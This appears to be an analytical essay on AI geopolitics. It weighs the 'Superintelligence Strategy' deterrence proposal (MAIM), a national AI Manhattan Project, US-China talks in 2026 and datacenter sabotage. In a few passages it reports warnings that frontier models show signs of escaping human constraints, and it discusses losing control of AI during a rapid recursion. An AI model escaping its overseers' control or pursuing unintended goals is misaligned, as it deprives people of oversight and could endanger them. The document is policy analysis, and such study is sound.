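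Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Laws use vague words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. Governments can clarify what they mean through continuing talks, and if talks fail, they can use a minor act of sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

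The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a company can automate its research in private. Some companies are open about their plans. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier developers are planning for a recursion, and jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It isn't clear at what point the US government would treat such a project as a threat, or at what point the Chinese government would see an American project that way.

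In their best reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and will not build the means to do so without a strong reason. They think deterrence provides that reason. They add that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the same inspections could enforce an earlier one. This concedes much of what Abecassis wants, because MAIM could develop into an enforced halt. The remaining dispute is whether states should start with threats or with an agreement.

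### Restraint without threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China renounce threats against each other's AI programs and formally promise not to attack them. They would watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. His proposal rules out preventive war but lets AI development continue.

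Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack could not succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against such fortification. Hiding the infrastructure would also make the MIRI treaty unworkable, because the treaty depends on knowing where the chips are.

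Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers one country total dominance. If he's right, there is little reason to threaten war over any particular step. But a promise not to attack would be hard to keep if AI systems that build better AI fit a decade of progress into a year. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change how both governments think, and he relies on resilience to absorb the shock.

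### Did the diplomacy of 2026 make restraint more plausible?

Hendrycks and colleagues called reciprocal restraint "implausible" when Washington and Beijing had no regular talks on superintelligence. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese version of the announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*.

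The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes. Neither government has explained how the agreement on military decisions would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

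Even if both sides keep this promise, it limits how armies use AI, not how capable the AI becomes. A general could accept it and still want the best hacking model, so it does little to weaken the paper's claim that armies will not give up dangerous capabilities.

The talks are weak evidence against the idea that states need the threat of sabotage before they will cooperate, since the published wording describes an exchange of views and contains no such threat. But the two governments have not agreed to any inspections, which are the hard part, and Hendrycks and Khoja could reasonably say that talking is easy. A hotline could also serve either plan, as an early step toward the MIRI treaty or as a way for rivals to explain their red lines under MAIM.

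More surprisingly, a Chinese essay from the same month, Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. If Chinese leaders come to believe this warning, they will see less to gain from cheating, and a halt will become easier to enforce.

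The essay does not call for slowing down, however, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan also blames unilateral export controls for destroying the trust that the great powers would need to control military AI and assess risks together. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint raises a difficulty for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want both tighter chip controls and China to open its datacenters to inspection.

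## Would a bid for AI monopoly provoke sabotage, as the paper assumes?

Superintelligence Strategy also bases its case against a monopoly on distrust between Washington and Beijing. In its hypothetical scenario, the US government uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. Leading researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, work there on a superintelligence meant to give the United States a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to spot the compound and move against it before the project succeeds or goes wrong.

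A diagram in the paper traces the possible outcomes, which depend on whether China sabotages the project, whether the United States keeps control of the recursion, and whether the recursion produces superintelligence or a new superweapon. In the example that Hendrycks and colleagues highlight, the US project outpaces China, nobody sabotages it, and the researchers stay in control. But they get neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, so the balance of power hardly changes, and China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The paper calls human extinction the worst outcome and extreme escalation the typical one, though "typical" is a judgment, since the paper gives no probabilities for the branches.

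Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post announcing the paper, adds some practical objections to an AI Manhattan Project. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. Protecting the project's secrets from a superpower would also take so much time and money that American AI would become less competitive. These problems would slow the project even if nobody attacked it.

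### The international version

The paper mentions a variant called "CERN for AI", in which an international consortium would lead AI development. The name comes from the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Hendrycks and colleagues liken this variant to the Baruch Plan and add only that policymakers have shown less interest in it.

That is a reason to spend little time on the idea, but doesn't refute it. MAIM had no following among policymakers in March 2025 either. The argument about sabotage is also weak against a consortium that includes China, since China would be attacking a project it partly owned and could inspect. The argument is stronger against a consortium of America's allies, which would look to Beijing much like an American project.

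In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Stopping all other projects would be the harder part, and it would need the same verification as an enforced moratorium. Without such a ban, the consortium would be one more competitor. Still, someone would have to run the supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues hope will follow MAIM, and a CERN for AI is an obvious candidate.

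### What supporters of a national project wrote

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, as MeriTalk reported. Its proposal was less dramatic than a desert compound. It would fund leading AI companies through multiyear contracts, according to Rinko (2024), in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, which moves a program's orders to the front of suppliers' queues. These ratings come from the Defense Production Act, so the paper is right about the law. But the commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategy, as Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission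 Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*.

The commission wrote about AGI, not superintelligence, but it defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that meets the second part of this definition is close to what the paper calls superintelligence.

The commission's recommendation less clearly calls for a monopoly. One commissioner said that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power, but a country can want to be first without planning to stop others from following. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute a goal to the commission that it did not state, though a nervous Chinese government might well make the same inference.

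Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came much closer to the strategy the paper attacks. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies. The core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and he wanted the United States and its allies to get it first.

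He did consider how rivals would react. He wanted the laboratories to tighten their security immediately to stop espionage. To prevent a last-ditch attack, he suggested that once America was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs.

This offer would probably come too late. China would have the most reason to attack shortly before an American victory became certain, and it would have to rely on a promise that nobody could enforce after that victory. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, struggles to imagine an American commitment that would still bind the United States once it was dominant. He mentions the possibility of building AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to create models without that safeguard, but he doubts that Washington would accept such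 a tight constraint.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, reported that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion datacenter out of action for at least six months. American datacenters also depend on Chinese components. The Harrises concluded that a superintelligence project would need security built into its sites, supply chains and staffing from the start. Their findings support *Superintelligence Strategy*'s claim that current datacenters are easy to sabotage. But the Harrises treat this as a fault to fix, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their datacenters vulnerable.

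### Would China attack?

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three steps and gives his own probability for each:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both of these happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

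Multiplying his three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so by his own numbers the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that China does serious damage and the United States then backs down. The other 17% is the chance that China does serious damage and the United States carries on, which is the most likely route to a major war.

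For the case against a Manhattan Project, 42% is the more useful figure. It may be too low, because it leaves out attacks that cause shorter delays, and because an openly declared bid for dominance would alarm China more than ordinary commercial progress. It also covers only China, and Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to sabotage American AI, since it has little hope of competing. Even so, 42% is far lower than the paper's claim that states "will not sit by quietly" implies.

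The evidence on what China expects is mixed. Mazarr wrote that, by most accounts, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching and thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. The essay in Qiushi suggests that some people in Beijing now take an intelligence explosion seriously, but it warned about AI escaping human control, not about American conquest.

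Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments need little foresight to prepare, because intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands plan to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Many American security analysts already understand what superintelligence could mean, and Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. This is a convincing argument about preparation, but ordering an attack on American soil is a much bigger decision, and an analyst who understands the danger may not persuade the person who has to make it.

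Mowshowitz doubts the prediction because states rarely strike preventively. The United States let the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons. It considered attacking China's nuclear program before the first Chinese test in 1964 but held back. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

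Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran, but the comparison fails because China would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. They also argue that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms about datacenters may be changing, since Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But that happened during a war, and the targets were not on a nuclear power's territory.

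### Would an attack stop the project?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that China could count on sabotage succeeding, because companies can rebuild a datacenter or move a training run elsewhere, and a determined government could put its computers underground. Readers of Hendrycks's post made similar points. One wrote that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that American companies have dozens of large datacenter campuses.

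The United States could also deter the saboteurs. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat to show that deterrence can work without a precise red line. If such threats work, they should make China hesitate before attacking a power plant that serves an American datacenter.

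Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier datacenters are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is very lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. That would avoid an attack on American soil, but the most direct method, blockading or invading Taiwan, could itself start a war.

Superintelligence Strategy has a better answer to the objection that victims may not know who attacked them. Nuclear deterrence depends on identifying the attacker because it threatens retaliation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) only requires a government to expect that someone will disable its AI project, which an anonymous attacker can do as well as a known one.

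Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were more worried about escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), they argued that neither side could tell when the moment of danger had arrived, so each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later restated their case and added that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack, which gives both sides a reason to move faster.

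Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat of sabotage gives a government any reason to stop. It would lose its project whether it halted voluntarily or was attacked, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the government would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Rivals could begin with minor sabotage, aimed at especially risky methods such as a recursion, to push the project toward safer ones. If the government hardened its datacenters and refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would persist against this response regardless of the consequences.

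Those costs are real, and they might change the mind of a government that was already unsure. If the government was determined, the sequence that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would lead to repeated attacks and then to what they call "sober next steps". It's difficult to see how those steps would fall short of war.

The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that disabling such a project is self-defense. Their argument is reasonable if the project really is a bid for dominance. But a state that sabotaged a commercial datacenter by mistake would be the aggressor, and the RAND researchers expect such mistakes.

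Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They give this answer to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, which warns that states cannot see rivals' progress clearly. Poor intelligence about rivals would be dangerous even without MAIM. But governments can decide how many cyberweapons to aim at each other's datacenters, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise them to build more.

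### Two conclusions from one prediction

The case against a Manhattan Project and the case for MAIM both depend on sabotage being likely and effective. If China would probably do nothing, MAIM would not deter the American project, and it could go ahead. If China attacked and failed, the project would continue during a crisis. A supporter of monopoly can therefore treat most criticism of MAIM as a reason to pursue the project.

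Wildeford and Delaney write that a government that drew that lesson could promise massive retaliation for any attack, fortify its datacenters and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines and escalation ladders. The vulnerability of an American project therefore depends partly on American policy. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that sabotage would succeed and also recommend policies that would help it succeed. One reader of Hendrycks's post complained that the paper presents what its authors want as inevitable.

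Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a better argument against monopoly in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, a race could provoke a war, because rivals would have reason to attack before they lost. It would also reward whoever spent the least time on safety, making loss of control more likely. Even if a democracy won, the people in charge of the project would have enough power to undermine it. If the assumptions are false, there is little reason to race.

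The argument about war is open to the same doubts as MAIM because it depends on rivals acting. The argument about control avoids those doubts, since a hurried recursion could go wrong even if every foreign government did nothing, and it would be more likely to run to completion if nobody interrupted it. This is also the strongest objection to a Manhattan Project in Superintelligence Strategy, though the paper's paragraph on monopoly puts more weight on China's response.

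Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer restraint if it were confident that the other would also show restraint. Aschenbrenner, a supporter of monopoly, instead wanted one side to have a lead of perhaps two years rather than two months, so that it could slow down when the work became dangerous. Whether a monopoly project could be careful therefore depends on the size of its lead.

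### Is a monopoly within reach?

The American lead is currently small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind. The two figures measure different things and exclude unreleased models, but neither is evidence that the United States is pulling away. Wildeford and Delaney add that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

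Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could change this quickly. Suppose a recursion speeds up progress tenfold, as the paper assumes, and an American project starts one three months before a Chinese project does. In those three months, the American project makes 30 months of progress at the old pace. If the Chinese project then runs equally fast, it stays that far behind, which might matter a great deal in a war.

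In calendar time, though, the Chinese project is still only three months behind. If the Americans paused for three months to check whether their AI was safe, they would lose their whole lead. A recursion can turn a short lead into a large advantage in ability without giving the leader any more time to be careful.

A shortage of chips could make the gap grow. If the Chinese recursion achieved only a fivefold speedup, then a year after the American one began, China would be 75 months of ordinary progress behind. It would need another 15 months to reach the level the Americans had already reached. The Americans could then pause for a long time, but they would first have to get through a year of recursion at a pace that, according to the paper, is likely to end in loss of control. China would also have that year to steal the model or attack.

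Even a lead of several years might not produce a strategic monopoly, because China would still have nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense against it. The attacker could never test such a complex operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

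If Fearon is right, the United States has less to gain from a monopoly project and China has less reason to attack it. But both governments would have to believe him. Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first, even if such a strike was never technically possible.
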